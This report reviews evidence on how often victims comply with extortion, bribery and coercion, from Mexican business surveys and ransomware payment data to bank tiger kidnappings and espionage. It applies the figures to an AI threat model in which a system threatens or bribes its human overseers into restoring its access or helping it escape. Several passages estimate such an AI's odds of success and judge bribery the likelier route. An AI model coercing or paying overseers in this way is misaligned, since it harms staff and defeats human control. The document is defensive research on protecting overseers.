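Most of the extortion victims whom researchers have counted did not comply, but compliance can vary greatly with how the demand is made. In Mexico in 2023, businesses complied with about two-thirds of demands made in person, but with only about 6 percent of those made by phone or other remote means. Compliance rates also depend on which cases are counted. Some published rates cover every threat that a sample of businesses received, some cover one company's clients, and some cover only organisations whose computers had already stopped working.

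### Businesses in Mexico

Mexico has unusually good data because its national statistics agency, INEGI, regularly surveys a random sample of businesses about crimes against them, including unreported crimes and failed extortion attempts. Estévez-Soto (2021), in *Determinants of extortion compliance*, used one of these surveys to study why some victims comply and others refuse. Earlier research, mostly theoretical or experimental, had suggested that people comply when they think they are likely to be punished for refusing. Estévez-Soto found that compliance was relatively rare and depended mainly on the type of extortion, whether the offenders had weapons, and how many offenders there were. The characteristics of the business and its area had comparatively small effects.

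INEGI's *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización de Empresas* (2024) estimates that criminals made 747,000 extortion attempts against businesses in 2023, and that the business handed over what the criminals demanded in 14.9 percent of them. INEGI questioned the most senior person at each of 36,892 sampled private establishments. The rate is per attempt, so a shop that received five threats counts five times.

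Of these attempts, 84.1 percent came by telephone and 0.7 percent by electronic or other means. The remaining 15.2 percent took place in the street or on the premises, or were part of a *cobro de piso*, a regular fee that a gang charges a business for being allowed to operate. In this last group, which can loosely be called in-person extortion, 67.0 percent of victims complied. The rate for remote extortion, x, follows from these figures:

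0.149 = 0.152 × 0.670 + 0.848 × x

This gives x ≈ 0.056, or about 6 percent. In-person extorters therefore made fewer than one in six attempts but about two-thirds of the successful ones. The same calculation works for earlier years.

| Year | All extortion: victims complied | Share of extortion in person | In person: victims complied | Remote: victims complied (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
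| 2011 | 14.2% | 11.6% | 44.7% | about 10% |
| 2013 | 21.5% | 28.9% | 59.5% | about 6% |
| 2015 | 5.9% | 11.7% | 35.2% | about 2% |
| 2017 | 8.3% | 12.8% | 50.2% | about 2% |
| 2019 | 6.2% | 7.3% | 44.6% | about 3% |
| 2021 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 44.8% | about 3% |
| 2023 | 14.9% | 15.2% | 67.0% | about 6% |

The overall rate at which Mexican businesses complied with extortion more than doubled between 2021 and 2023, partly because the mixture of crimes changed. If victims of each type had complied as often as in 2021, the larger share of in-person extortion would by itself have raised the overall rate from 6.7 to about 9.6 percent. The rest of the rise came from victims of both types giving in more often than before.

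Estévez-Soto had earlier argued, in RUSI's *Flawed Measurements of Organised Crime Activities*, that telephone and in-person extortion are separate crimes. Telephone extortion resembles a mass scam. Many of the calls come from prisons, and most people who ignore them are in little danger. An in-person extorter has at least shown that he can reach the victim. In Estévez-Soto's preliminary findings, in-person extortion was 8.5 times more likely than telephone extortion to make the victim comply, and 5.4 times more likely to lead to reprisals if the victim refused. In the worst case the article describes, attackers set fire to a casino in Monterrey in 2011 after it refused to pay, and 52 people died. The victims with the most reason to expect harm therefore complied most often, as the compliance formula would predict.

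Extortionists sometimes follow up remote threats in person. Newsday reported that a caller demanded 10,000 pesos (about $500) a week from a Mexico City shop owner. He refused, and over the next several years he faced more threats, visits from thugs and armed robberies, until he closed the shop, which his grandfather had opened in 1936. A low compliance rate for phone threats therefore doesn't justify telling someone who has received one that it must be empty.

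### Weapons, and the link between complying and keeping quiet

Extortion victims in Mexico were more likely to comply when the offender had a firearm than when the offender had another weapon or none. *Firearms and Extortions in Mexico, 2012 to 2021* (Weigend Vargas, Pérez Ricart and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,619 extortions that people had described in national crime surveys. The offenders had a firearm in 40 percent of cases, another weapon in 8 percent and no weapon in 52 percent. The study used logistic regression to allow for differences between the victims and between the crimes. Victims who faced a firearm were also less likely to report the crime to the police, mainly because they feared reprisals.

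In these real crimes, too, the victims most likely to comply were the least likely to report. This second finding supports the earlier warning against multiplying average rates of compliance and silence. However, so many of these offenders were armed that the sample must contain far more face-to-face extortion than is typical, so the size of the effect may be different for threats made by message.

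Location appears to affect who receives threats more than who gives in to them. *Living in Fear*, a survey of extortion by Mexican drug-trafficking organisations, found more extortion where rival groups were fighting over territory. Estévez-Soto found that area had a small effect on what victims do once threatened.

The Mexican evidence suggests that whether an extorter can get close to a victim and show a weapon matters more than how easily the victim is intimidated. The evidence for this is incomplete, because Estévez-Soto compared businesses, not the temperaments of individual victims. Still, an employer can control who enters a building much more easily than it can predict which employee would panic.

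An AI system would make its threats remotely unless it recruited someone to deliver them. An earlier illustration of threats sent to many people assumed that one recipient in ten would give in and keep quiet. If only 6 percent did so, and a fifth of recipients still reported the threat, the threatener's best chance of success would fall from about 17 percent to about 11 percent. Even this overstates the threatener's chances somewhat, because some of those who comply would also tell someone. But 6 percent may be too low for an AI system working inside a company, which might have read an overseer's messages, whereas many telephone extorters know almost nothing about the people they call.

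### Ransomware and stolen data

Companies face remote threats from extorters who have real leverage over them. Ransomware is software that encrypts an organisation's data, and the attackers offer to sell the key that unlocks it. Many attackers also steal a copy of the data and threaten to publish it, and some steal the data without encrypting it. A threat to release stolen data is the closest organisational equivalent of blackmail, since the victim can keep working and the harm comes from exposure.

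Coveware, a company that helps organisations respond to cyber extortion, publishes the share of its clients that pay. *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that in the third quarter of 2025, 23 percent paid across all types of attack and 19 percent paid where the attackers had only stolen data. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, the rate for data theft alone had fallen to 15 percent. Both that rate and the overall rate were the lowest Coveware had recorded.

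These percentages describe organisations that hired Coveware, and other victims may pay more or less often. Some may never call anyone because they can restore their systems without help, and others because they decide to pay within the hour. Coveware argues strongly against paying to suppress stolen data, so its clients' decisions partly reflect its advice. Because it sells incident response, it also has a commercial interest in showing that victims who get expert help can refuse. The figures may still be accurate, and if advice did lower the payment rate, that would be encouraging for employers who want to advise their own staff. But Coveware has no comparison group of similar victims who received no advice.

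Victims of encryption seem to pay only slightly more often than victims of theft alone. Coveware confirmed encryption in nearly nine out of ten of its cases in the third quarter of 2025, so the payment rate in those cases was probably only 23 or 24 percent, against 19 percent for theft alone. One might expect a larger gap because of the assurance problem, since a company can test a key as soon as it buys one but can't check whether stolen data has been deleted. Backups may explain why the gap is so small, because a company that can restore its own data doesn't need a key.

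Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, reports a steeper decline. Its payment rate fell from 78.9 percent in 2022 to 72.2 percent in 2023, 63.8 percent in 2024 and 28.8 percent in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) reports that Chainalysis attributes the latest fall to better incident response, closer scrutiny by regulators, action against the gangs, and flaws in some ransomware that let victims decrypt their data for free.

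Both the numerator and the denominator of that fraction are uncertain. Chainalysis counts only the payments it can trace, and its totals tend to grow as it identifies more of them. Its estimate of ransomware revenue for 2024 rose from $813 million to $892 million. Marrinan (2026) explains in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that such firms report only what they can establish with more than 99 percent accuracy, so they miss many criminal transactions. If the 2025 revenue figure of $820 million rose to $900 million and the number of known payments grew in proportion, the payment rate would be about 32 percent instead of 29.

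The number of attacks is even less reliable. Chainalysis appears to use attacks that the criminals claim, often on websites where they name victims to press them to pay. A company that pays quickly may never appear there, while one large campaign can add hundreds of names at once. Check Point Research (2026) found that a single campaign by the group Cl0p added about 390 victims in the first quarter of 2025, when all other groups together listed 1,894. Claimed attacks rose by 50 percent in 2025. Had they stayed at the 2024 level, the same number of payments would have given a rate of about 43 percent. That is still well below 63.8 percent, so the rise in claimed attacks explains only part of the decline.

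A survey by the security company Sophos (2026) found that 48 percent of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, in line with a four-year average of about half. Attackers managed to encrypt data in 56 percent of attacks, so if no other victims paid, the rate across all attacks would be 0.56 × 0.48, or about 27 percent, close to the other two figures. State and local governments paid most often of any sector, at 72 percent, so a public role evidently does not guarantee that an organisation will refuse, at least when an attack stops it from providing services that people need.

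Threats to publish data usually fail, but a few bring in large payments. Coveware's clients made an average payment of about $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, while the median was only $150,000. A handful of very large payments raised the average, mainly because of a campaign against prominent law firms by a group that had stolen confidential legal records. A 15 percent average is therefore a poor guide to how staff who oversee AI would respond if they had an unusually damaging secret, because their position would be closer to the law firms' than to the typical client's.

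### What happened after victims paid

Ransomware cases also provide some of the clearest evidence that promises to delete data are unreliable. In February 2024, police took over the systems of the gang LockBit and found that it had kept data that victims had paid it to delete. Before then, many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because it seemed to have a financial interest in keeping its word, and stolen data rarely became public in the few months after a payment. They had mistaken the lack of leaks in that period for evidence that the gang had deleted the data.

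The victims underestimated r, the term in the compliance formula for the chance that the harm comes even after the victim complies. They paid to end the threat, but the payment only delayed it for an unknown time. An engineer who gives in to a blackmailer would make the same mistake if she concluded after six months of silence that the matter was closed.

A blackmailer may also be unable to keep a promise because other people hold copies of the material. In June 2026, attackers stole customer records from the software company Klue, along with information about many of its clients. According to Coveware, someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second criminal group had kept the victims' names and samples of the data, which left those victims exposed to further demands. If the blackmailer were an AI system, its promise might not bind other copies of the model or other agents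 with which it had shared a file.

Several experts told The Record that victims who pay are more likely to be attacked again, because criminals now know that they will pay. This is plausible, but a higher rate of repeat attacks among payers would not prove it. Organisations with weak defences might be more likely both to pay and to be attacked again, even if paying made no difference. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare payers with similar victims who refused.

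Repeat victimisation is common in Mexico too. *Factors associated with extortion compliance in Mexico*, a conference abstract, notes that extortion falls heavily on a small group of businesses that suffer it repeatedly. It adds that earlier analyses could not distinguish attempted from completed extortion, so they could not show whether the repeat victims were the ones who had paid. INEGI's figures for all types of crime also suggest repeat victimisation, as 1.3 million businesses suffered 2.9 million crimes in 2023, an average of 2.2 each.

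Experience can make victims less compliant. Coveware reports that some large companies have had the same customer data stolen more than once in a year, and that dealing with these gangs once is enough to teach a company how little it gains by negotiating. An inexpensive briefing on what happened to LockBit's paying victims could teach staff the same lesson before any threat arrives.

### Threats to expose intimate images

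People threatened with the release of intimate images often tell nobody, whereas a company whose files a gang has stolen can call lawyers, its board and a negotiator. Sextortion is therefore closer than corporate extortion to what a blackmailed overseer would face. Because there was so little evidence about the crime, Edwards and Hollely (2023), in *Online sextortion*, analysed more than 23,000 anonymous reports from victims, collected through online support. They describe sextortion as an organised form of blackmail that can do serious financial and psychological harm.

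A collection like this can show what the crime looks like, but it is a poor basis for a compliance rate. People write to a support service when they are frightened or the threats have continued. Those who heard nothing more after ignoring a message or paying once have little reason to write. The reports will therefore tend to overstate how often threats continue after payment, and they could misstate the compliance rate in either direction. For a reliable rate, researchers need to ask a random sample of adults whether they have ever received such a threat, as INEGI does with businesses.

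It would be a mistake to apply the 15 percent compliance rate for corporate data theft to individuals until researchers have asked them whether they complied. A leak may embarrass a company's directors, but most of them will not feel that it has exposed their private lives. Shame and isolation would make an individual more likely than a company to comply when the same information is at stake. But a private person may have little money, which would lower the rate of compliance with demands for money even if she is just as frightened.

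### Extortion in the laboratory

Experiments, unlike surveys, can control what victims know. *Fairness and compliance in the extortion game* (Andrighetto, Grieco and Conte, 2015) introduced a game in which one player demands part of another's earnings, the victim decides whether to comply, and the extorter can punish a refusal. Extorters demanded larger amounts from victims who had earned more, but similar shares of their earnings. They also demanded more if they thought a higher demand was fair. They rarely punished anyone.

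In a later version with several victims, extorters again took rather small sums and rarely punished victims, though punishment worked when they used it. When victims could see how the others had responded, conformity did more than punishment to make them comply. Extorters who had chosen the role asked for less than those who had not, so people who volunteer to threaten others may not always make the largest demands.

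Participants in a laboratory don't fear for their children or careers, so the experiments cannot show how often an overseer would give in. They are useful for their finding about other victims. Someone threatened privately at work normally doesn't know what colleagues did in the same position, so the threatener can claim that they all complied. An employer can correct this by telling staff about past cases in which people refused or came forward, without naming them. Hearing about refusals should make refusal easier if people conform to refusal as well as compliance, although the experiment's main finding was about compliance.

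### Comparing the rates

Estimates of how often victims of extortion comply differ by a factor of more than ten, mostly because they cover different types of threat and use different denominators.

| Cases in the denominator | Period | Victims complied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of Mexican businesses, remote | 2023 | about 6% | Calculated from INEGI |
| Extortion of Mexican businesses, all types | 2023 | 14.9% | INEGI |
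| Coveware clients, data theft only | Second quarter of 2026 | 15% | Coveware |
| Coveware clients, data theft only | Third quarter of 2025 | 19% | Coveware |
| Coveware clients, all attacks | Third quarter of 2025 | 23% | Coveware |
| Ransomware attacks, payments traced by Chainalysis | 2025 | 28.8% | Computing |
| Organisations whose data attackers had encrypted | 2026 survey | 48% | Sophos |
| Extortion of Mexican businesses, in person | 2023 | 67.0% | INEGI |

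Mass threats lower the average compliance rate. An extorter who phones a thousand strangers gets perhaps sixty to comply, while one who visits ten shops gets six or seven. The combined rate is about 7%, which greatly understates the danger to the shopkeepers. An employer should therefore consider which kind of threat its staff are likely to receive before relying on an average.

Silent payers push the measured rates down as well. A victim who has paid may be ashamed, may fear the extorter, or may have broken a rule by paying, and so may not mention the incident even to a survey interviewer. The manager whom INEGI questions may also not know that an employee paid. Suppose that a share d of those who comply conceal the whole incident, and that everyone who refuses is willing to talk about it. If the measured rate is m, the true rate is

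m / (1 − d × (1 − m))

With INEGI's 14.9 percent and an invented d of one half, the true rate would be about 26 percent. *Living in Fear* reduced this problem by using a list experiment. Respondents see a list of statements and report only how many are true, and some see a list with one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people the sensitive statement applies to, without revealing who they are.

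Counting compliance as a yes or no also simplifies what victims do. In *Against the Odds*, Bergmann, Bull and Gude (2024) used business surveys and 103 interviews to study how small firms in San Salvador manage extortion, and they dispute the usual assumption that such firms are passive victims. A shopkeeper who negotiates a lower payment or keeps postponing it has neither fully complied nor refused. Overseers have fewer ways to bargain, but they could still delay, which would give colleagues time to notice the coercion.

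Almost all of these rates concern demands for money, usually modest ones. INEGI puts the average cost of an extortion to a Mexican business at 8,967 pesos in 2018 prices, less than for any other type of crime it lists. An overseer would instead have to break the rules of her job, and her sense of duty should make her less willing to comply than a shopkeeper. But restoring a system's access requires no savings and may take only a minute, so she may be able to comply even if she could never have met a demand for money.

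## Employees coerced for their access: banks, ports and espionage

Criminals sometimes threaten employees to make them use their access, for example to open a vault, release a shipping container or copy a classified file. These crimes are the closest parallel to coercing an overseer, because the victim cannot end the threat by paying and few other people could do what the criminal wants. They are harder to study than extortion for money because no survey like INEGI's covers them. Most of the evidence comes from police counts, individual cases and one long-running American database of spies.

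### Tiger kidnapping of bank staff

In a tiger kidnapping, criminals hold an employee or a relative hostage to force the employee to use their work access for the crime. The best-known case took place in Belfast in December 2004, when a gang took relatives of two Northern Bank officials hostage and told the men to go to work as usual. Both complied, and the gang left with £26.5 million in cash. In February 2009 another gang held three people in Ireland, including the girlfriend of a junior Bank of Ireland employee, and made him take €7.6 million from the bank's cash centre in Dublin.

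Refusing must have seemed extremely dangerous. In the compliance formula, H was the death of someone close to the employee, and p must have looked close to 1 because the gang already held the hostages. The assurance problem was also weaker than in blackmail. Nearly everyone would probably comply in this position, as the employees in both robberies did. But these cases are famous because so much money was stolen, and the Irish and British counts do not record how many employees complied.

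Such robberies rarely stay secret, because the bank soon finds that the cash is missing. Sometimes a hostage raises the alarm first. In a 2009 case in Dublin, a six-year-old boy did so after becoming the first of the hostages to free himself, according to The Irish Times' *Third kidnapping this year involving B of I staff*. If an overseer restored an AI system's access under the same pressure, nothing would be missing, so her employer might not find out unless somebody reviewed the change.

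Prosecutors later accused one of the coerced Northern Bank officials of helping the gang, but a court acquitted him in 2008.

### How common it was

The Irish police, the Garda Síochána, counted 36 tiger kidnappings between 2005 and November 2013 that involved staff of companies signed up to its protocols for dealing with the crime. A minister gave the yearly figures to parliament (Oireachtas, *Dáil Éireann Debate*, 2013).

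| Year | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 1 |
| 2006 | 4 |
| 2007 | 5 |
| 2008 | 2 |
| 2009 | 6 |
| 2010 | 8 |
| 2011 | 7 |
| 2012 | 1 |
| 2013, to 19 November | 2 |

The figures are inexact. For 2007, the Oireachtas' *Crime Levels* (2010) gives a corrected count of one incident, not five. The difference may be due to scope, since that answer concerned staff of financial institutions, while the later one covered every company in the scheme. The crime is very rare even by the higher figures.

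Counts for the United Kingdom conflict. IFSEC Global's *Eye of the tiger*, a security trade press article, gives seven reported cases in 2001 and 20 in 2006. The Irish Examiner's *Concern over spread of 'tiger kidnappings'* cites an unnamed source who put the number at around 48 in Northern Ireland alone in 2004. The 2004 and 2006 figures could both be right only if the crime became much rarer within two years or the counts used different definitions. *Eye of the tiger* describes a shift from fake kidnappings to real ones, so a total may depend on whether it includes the fake ones.

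General kidnapping statistics are no substitute for figures on tiger kidnapping. The Journal's *There were 25% more kidnappings in Ireland last year* explains that the official category covers "kidnapping and related offences", many of them far less serious. In November 2009 a speaker in the Oireachtas cited an 86 percent rise in kidnappings as evidence that the state was soft on tiger kidnappers.

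The crime is probably rare partly because it takes so much work. RANE's *Ireland the latest tiger kidnapping trend* (2006) points out that it usually needs several people and a good deal of surveillance beforehand. IFSEC Global adds that many would-be offenders give up while they are still watching the target. Those attempts fail before any threat is made, so they do not appear in any compliance rate.

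### What the banks changed

Irish banks already had agreed procedures at the time of the €7.6 million robbery, and the justice minister criticised Bank of Ireland for failing to follow them. The police keep the details secret, but in October 2010 the minister told the Oireachtas (2010) that such procedures typically set up crisis management teams and put the safe return of the hostages before arrests. He wanted banks to call the police as early as possible and to have systems that would stop an employee under duress from getting at large amounts of cash.

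Limiting access to cash is the more dependable of these two measures, because it works even if an employee does everything the gang asks. Early contact with the police depends on someone taking a risk while the hostages are still in danger. The minister said experience had proved that following the protocols helped the police foil the crime and make arrests, but he gave no figures.

In November 2009 the minister described the procedures to the Oireachtas (2009) as detailed and comprehensive, yet the yearly number of tiger kidnappings still rose to its peak in 2010. The existence of procedures therefore cannot by itself explain the later fall.

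The fall was probably real. From 2009 to 2011 there were seven cases a year on average. At that rate there would have been about 13 between January 2012 and mid-November 2013, but the police recorded three. If the cases were independent, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be below one in a thousand. That exaggerates the certainty, partly because the dividing line between the two periods was chosen after looking at the figures. The cases were also not independent. RANE reports that Irish police believed some of the earlier kidnappings were related, and if one gang was behind several of the later cases too, a few arrests could have caused much of the drop.

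Evidence from Belgium suggests that banks are robbed less when their branches hold less cash. Over ten years, robberies of Belgian banks fell from 44 to one, according to Belga's *Just one bank robbery occurred in Belgium in 2021*. An employee of the country's financial federation said the main reason was that branches now hold hardly any cash. The figures cover all kinds of bank robbery, so they don't show whether tiger kidnappings fell too, but a gang has less reason to coerce a manager whose branch holds little cash.

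After the robbery, Northern Bank recalled its banknotes and issued new ones, which made part of the stolen money worthless. In terms of the five steps, the threat had succeeded at every step up to and including silence, and the bank then weakened the effect. An organisation that can quickly cancel any access granted to an AI system can limit the harm in the same way, and cancelling a permission is much cheaper than replacing banknotes.

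### Port workers and container codes

Drug traffickers put pressure on port workers to help them get cocaine out of terminals. In 2023 Europol, the European Union's police agency, drew attention to the theft and sale of the codes that authorise a driver to collect a container. These codes were worth a great deal to traffickers, and a clerk who could see one could hand it over without touching any drugs. Traffickers mostly paid for this kind of help, but they also threatened people.

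Antwerp and Rotterdam have since moved from such codes to a digital right to collect the container, which passes only between identified companies. A clerk can no longer give the container away by repeating a number, and each transfer leaves a record of who made it. The change also protects staff, because a trafficker gains little by threatening a clerk who has no code to hand over.

The effect of the change is harder to measure, because cocaine seizures fall both when less arrives and when smugglers hide it better. Traffickers may also turn to people whose help they still need, such as drivers or crane operators. Similarly, taking a password away from AI administrators may move the threat to whoever can issue a new one.

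Police can learn about drug trafficking without reports from threatened staff. In 2024, Belgian courts handed down prison sentences totalling 1,893 years in drug cases where police access to the encrypted phone networks EncroChat and Sky ECC was decisive, according to Belgium's federal police (Federale Politie, 2025). The force's Antwerp branch started a project that year called Breaking the Broker, which exchanges information on cocaine trafficking by sea. Messages on encrypted networks can expose a corrupt or coerced worker who never reported anything, but they cannot show how many workers traffickers approached in person or how many of those refused.

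### What made Americans spy

Spies are insiders whose access a foreign government wants. The US Defense Department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) keeps a database of Americans who committed espionage and related offences. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analysed 209 who began between 1947 and 2015. Researchers used published sources to identify each person's motives and judged which was strongest.

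| Sole or main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 (49%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 (25%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 (13%) |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 (9%) |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 (2%) |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 (2%) |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause first, so it includes ideology. Coercion was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began before 1980. It was at least part of the motive for 11, or about 5 percent.

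These are shares of people who spied, so they do not show how often people give in to threats. The database leaves out anyone who refused a blackmailer and reported the approach, and anyone who gave in but escaped detection. Spies' own accounts probably make coercion look more common than it was, which makes the low number more convincing. A spy facing prison has good reason to say that somebody forced him, and Herbig warns that offenders, once caught, tend to view their past intentions generously.

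Still, the absence of coerced spies since 1980 is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 67 people who began spying in 1990 or later, 60 percent volunteered, so no one needed to coerce them. Foreign intelligence services recruited about 60 percent of the rest, or roughly 16 people, and family and friends recruited the others. Even if these services had coerced 17 percent of their recruits, a random group of 16 would include no coerced spies about one time in twenty.

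Herbig attributes the decline in coercion to the loss of two kinds of leverage. After the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, Soviet agents could no longer threaten relatives trapped in Eastern Europe, and as Americans became more accepting of homosexuality, threats to expose someone as gay lost much of their force. This explanation is plausible but does not fit the dates perfectly. The Iron Curtain stood for almost all of the 1980s, yet nobody who began spying in that decade did so mainly because of coercion.

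For decades the US government dismissed gay employees, partly because it believed foreign agents could blackmail them, but the threat of dismissal gave blackmailers more leverage. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it automatically removed staff from sensitive work for admitting to debts or an affair. It can remove that leverage more easily by letting staff disclose such things safely.

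Handlers also have reason to avoid threats, because they often want an agent to keep working for years, and a frightened agent may make mistakes or confess. Herbig quotes a CIA study that describes good handling as partly an effort to "stabilize and reassure the spy". An AI system that frightened an overseer into helping would run a similar risk if it needed her help repeatedly, but a smaller one if a single act were enough.

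Many people also spied to help somebody. Ingratiation, the wish to please a partner, friend or handler, rose from 6 percent of all recorded motives among the earliest group to 16 percent among the latest. An overseer who had grown attached to an AI system might help it without any threat, and screening only for signs of fear would miss this.

### Pressure through relatives in another country

Threats against relatives have continued since the Cold War. A government that wants to control someone living abroad may be able to reach that person's family at home. In 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official living in New Jersey return to China. The organisers had brought the former official's elderly father from China to pressure his son, but the son did not go back.

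The demand in that case was for him to return and had nothing to do with his access at work. It still shows that people with relatives within a government's reach do not always comply. However, one case is weak evidence of how often people comply, and those who quietly gave in would be much less likely to appear in court as witnesses.

For an employee in this position, a state is in some ways more dangerous than a bank robber. It does not need to hide a hostage, it can keep up the pressure indefinitely, and the employee's own police cannot protect her family in another country. The assurance problem is also worse, because her relatives remain within reach after she complies. Her employer cannot remove that leverage, but it can ensure that she cannot meet the demand alone. Excluding everyone with family abroad would be unfair and counterproductive, because it would give staff a reason to hide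 that they had been approached.

An AI system would not have this kind of power over anyone's relatives unless a government or some other group lent it theirs. The threat would then come from that group, and defences designed for foreign intelligence services would apply.

### Silver or lead

Drug cartels in Colombia became known for giving officials a choice of "plata o plomo", silver or lead, meaning a bribe or a bullet. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, model this choice. A group offers an official a bribe b and threatens her with harm H if she refuses. If C is what the corrupt act costs her, including her conscience and the risk of getting caught, she accepts when

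b + H ≥ C

This is close to the compliance formula with a bribe added. Dal Bó and colleagues assume that the group always keeps its word, so p is 1 and r is 0. If the group were less reliable, the left side would be b + (p − r) × H. The bribe and the threat can replace each other, so an official under threat will accept a smaller bribe.

They differ in when the group has to pay for them. A bribe costs the group money only if the official accepts, while a threat costs it effort and risk only if she refuses and it has to carry the threat out. Let g be the chance that she is able to accept and is not simply incorruptible or under somebody's supervision. A group that wants a favour worth V to it then expects to gain

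g × (V − cost of the bribe) − (1 − g) × cost of the punishment

In the model, each cost rises faster and faster as the bribe or punishment gets larger. Suppose that a bribe costs b², a punishment costs H², and C is 10. If g is 0.8, the group does best with a threat of 8 and a bribe of 2, because it will seldom have to carry out the threat. If g is 0.2, it does best with a threat of 2 and a bribe of 8. The result is the same if g stays at 0.8 but punishing becomes 16 times as expensive. The model therefore predicts that offenders will rely more on payment when many officials refuse or when harming them is difficult.

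In the same example, threats make corruption worthwhile for more groups. With bribes alone, the group would have to pay 10² = 100, so it would try only if the favour was worth at least that much. Adding threats when g is 0.8 lowers the minimum to 20. If refusals become common (g = 0.2), or punishment becomes 16 times as expensive, the minimum rises to 80.

An employer can also limit how much each employee controls. Dal Bó and colleagues find that limiting the resources an official controls can make her not worth bribing or threatening. Keeping less cash in a bank branch follows the same logic. An AI system has far less reason to threaten or pay an overseer whose approval grants it a day of limited access than one whose approval grants it permanent control of a data centre.

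There is unusually direct evidence about compliance from Colombia. In June 2002 the FARC, the country's main guerrilla group, demanded that 463 mayors resign and threatened them with kidnapping or death. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 (48 percent) had resigned. That rate is far above the 6 percent of Mexican businesses that complied with remote extortion, even though the guerrillas held no relatives hostage. The mayors knew the FARC could reach them, and resigning was lawful and took them out of the position that had made them targets.

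A threatened overseer at an AI developer may resign without doing what the threatener wanted. Her resignation could still help an AI system if nobody replaced her quickly, or if her replacement was easier to influence. Dal Bó and colleagues show that threats can also lower the quality of officials, because capable people choose safer careers. By one count, 1,600 of Colombia's 4,500 judges had received death threats. When court employees there went on strike in 1989, they asked for armoured cars and bulletproof vests rather than higher pay.

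Besides violence, they consider punishments such as lawsuits and smear campaigns, which an AI system could attempt without sending anyone to the victim's home. They also analyze immunity for officials, which protects honest officials from accusations manufactured by a pressure group but also shields corrupt ones when the courts work well. An employer faces the same trade-off when it receives an anonymous file about an overseer. It can promise not to suspend her on the strength of the file alone and still investigate its contents.

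### Why offenders often pay

The model predicts that an active group will use both bribes and threats, but in several recent cases criminals started with bribes. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support staff to copy customer data. The criminals then used the data to try to extort $20 million from the company, which refused and offered a reward of the same size for information leading to their arrest.

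The same year, a ransomware gang offered a BBC cybersecurity reporter 15 percent of any ransom in return for access to the BBC's systems, and later raised its offer to 25 percent. He told his editors. When he stalled, the gang bombarded his phone with login requests, and the BBC cut off his access as a precaution. The gang had misjudged its target, but the attempt took little effort and nobody had to go near him.

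Bribes can be small compared with the value of the access. James Fondren, one of Herbig's cases, began writing papers for a Chinese contact after retiring from the US Air Force and continued after he returned to work at the Pentagon with a top-secret clearance. An intermediary passed him between $800 and $1,500 for each paper. He wrote about 30 between 1997 and 2008, which would have earned him at most about $45,000. The FBI found him only after arresting the intermediary at Fondren's house.

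Bribery has another advantage that the model leaves out, because it helps offenders with the fourth step, silence, as well as the third. An employee who has taken money has committed an offence for personal gain and so has a strong reason to keep quiet. One who acted to save a hostage can go to the police as soon as the hostage is safe, and will probably have their sympathy. The payment also gives the offenders new leverage over the employee, as a concession to a blackmailer does.

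A bribe is also less alarming than a threat to an employee's children, and easier to ignore. An employee who turns down money may dismiss the offer as spam and tell nobody, which leaves the offender free to try someone else. A company that asks its staff to report threats should therefore ask them to report offers too, including ones that seem ridiculous.

Taking a relative hostage probably produces the highest compliance of any method described here, but an AI system would need other people to do it. Paying an employee requires only money and a way to send it, and a system that controlled some cryptocurrency could have both. On this evidence, an AI system is more likely to offer an overseer money than to arrange the kidnapping of a relative.

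## Whether victims report threats, and how employers can make reporting easier

Reporting a threat can defeat it even after the victim has given in, if the report comes soon enough. If an engineer restores an AI system's network access on Monday and tells her employer on Tuesday, her colleagues can cut the access off again, and the threatener has gained only one day. But one day may be enough if the system uses it to copy itself to computers outside the company.

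If a coerced engineer has a one in ten chance each day of telling someone, the chance that she is still silent is 90 percent after one day, 48 percent after a week and 4 percent after 30 days. An employer that kept new permissions provisional and limited for a month would then hear about nearly all such cases before the permissions took full effect. If they took full effect at once, the employer would usually hear too late. The month would probably help less than it does in this invented example, because someone who has kept quiet for a week may be less likely to speak up after that.

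### What people say they would do, and what victims did

People seem to overestimate how likely they are to go to the police. Matthijsse, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt (2025), in *To report or not to report*, surveyed Dutch freelancers and small and medium-sized businesses about ransomware. In the survey, 2,496 people who had never suffered an attack saw a realistic ransom note and a payment page with a running timer, and 92.2 percent said they would contact the police. Of 189 people who had suffered an attack, 17.5 percent had contacted the police and only 4.2 percent had made an official report.

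The attack in the scenario was worse than most of the real ones. Half of the readers were told they had no backup, while 90 percent of the actual victims had one. Nearly three-quarters of the readers expected some emotional effect, but only 37 percent of the victims had felt any. Still, this difference in severity explains little of the gap in reporting. Readers who expected no financial loss were less willing to report, but a rough calculation from the study's odds ratios suggests that about 85 percent of them would still have said they would report the attack.

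Matthijsse and colleagues suggest two other explanations. A scenario may fail to reproduce the stakes of a real attack, or people may sincerely intend to report and then run into obstacles. Either way, an employer's survey in which nearly all staff promise to report threats is poor evidence that they would.

Of the 158 victims who had not contacted the police, almost half (49.4 percent) said the main reason was that they had solved the problem themselves or with someone's help. Another 18.4 percent thought the police would do nothing. Only one person named fear of revenge as the main reason, and three named shame at being a victim.

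These figures are weak evidence about how often fear and shame keep people quiet, because only 28 of the 189 victims had faced a threat to publish stolen data. Most of the 189 had a technical problem that a specialist could fix, and 61 percent called a cybersecurity or IT company. If someone threatens to publish an engineer's medical records, she cannot hand the problem to a technician.

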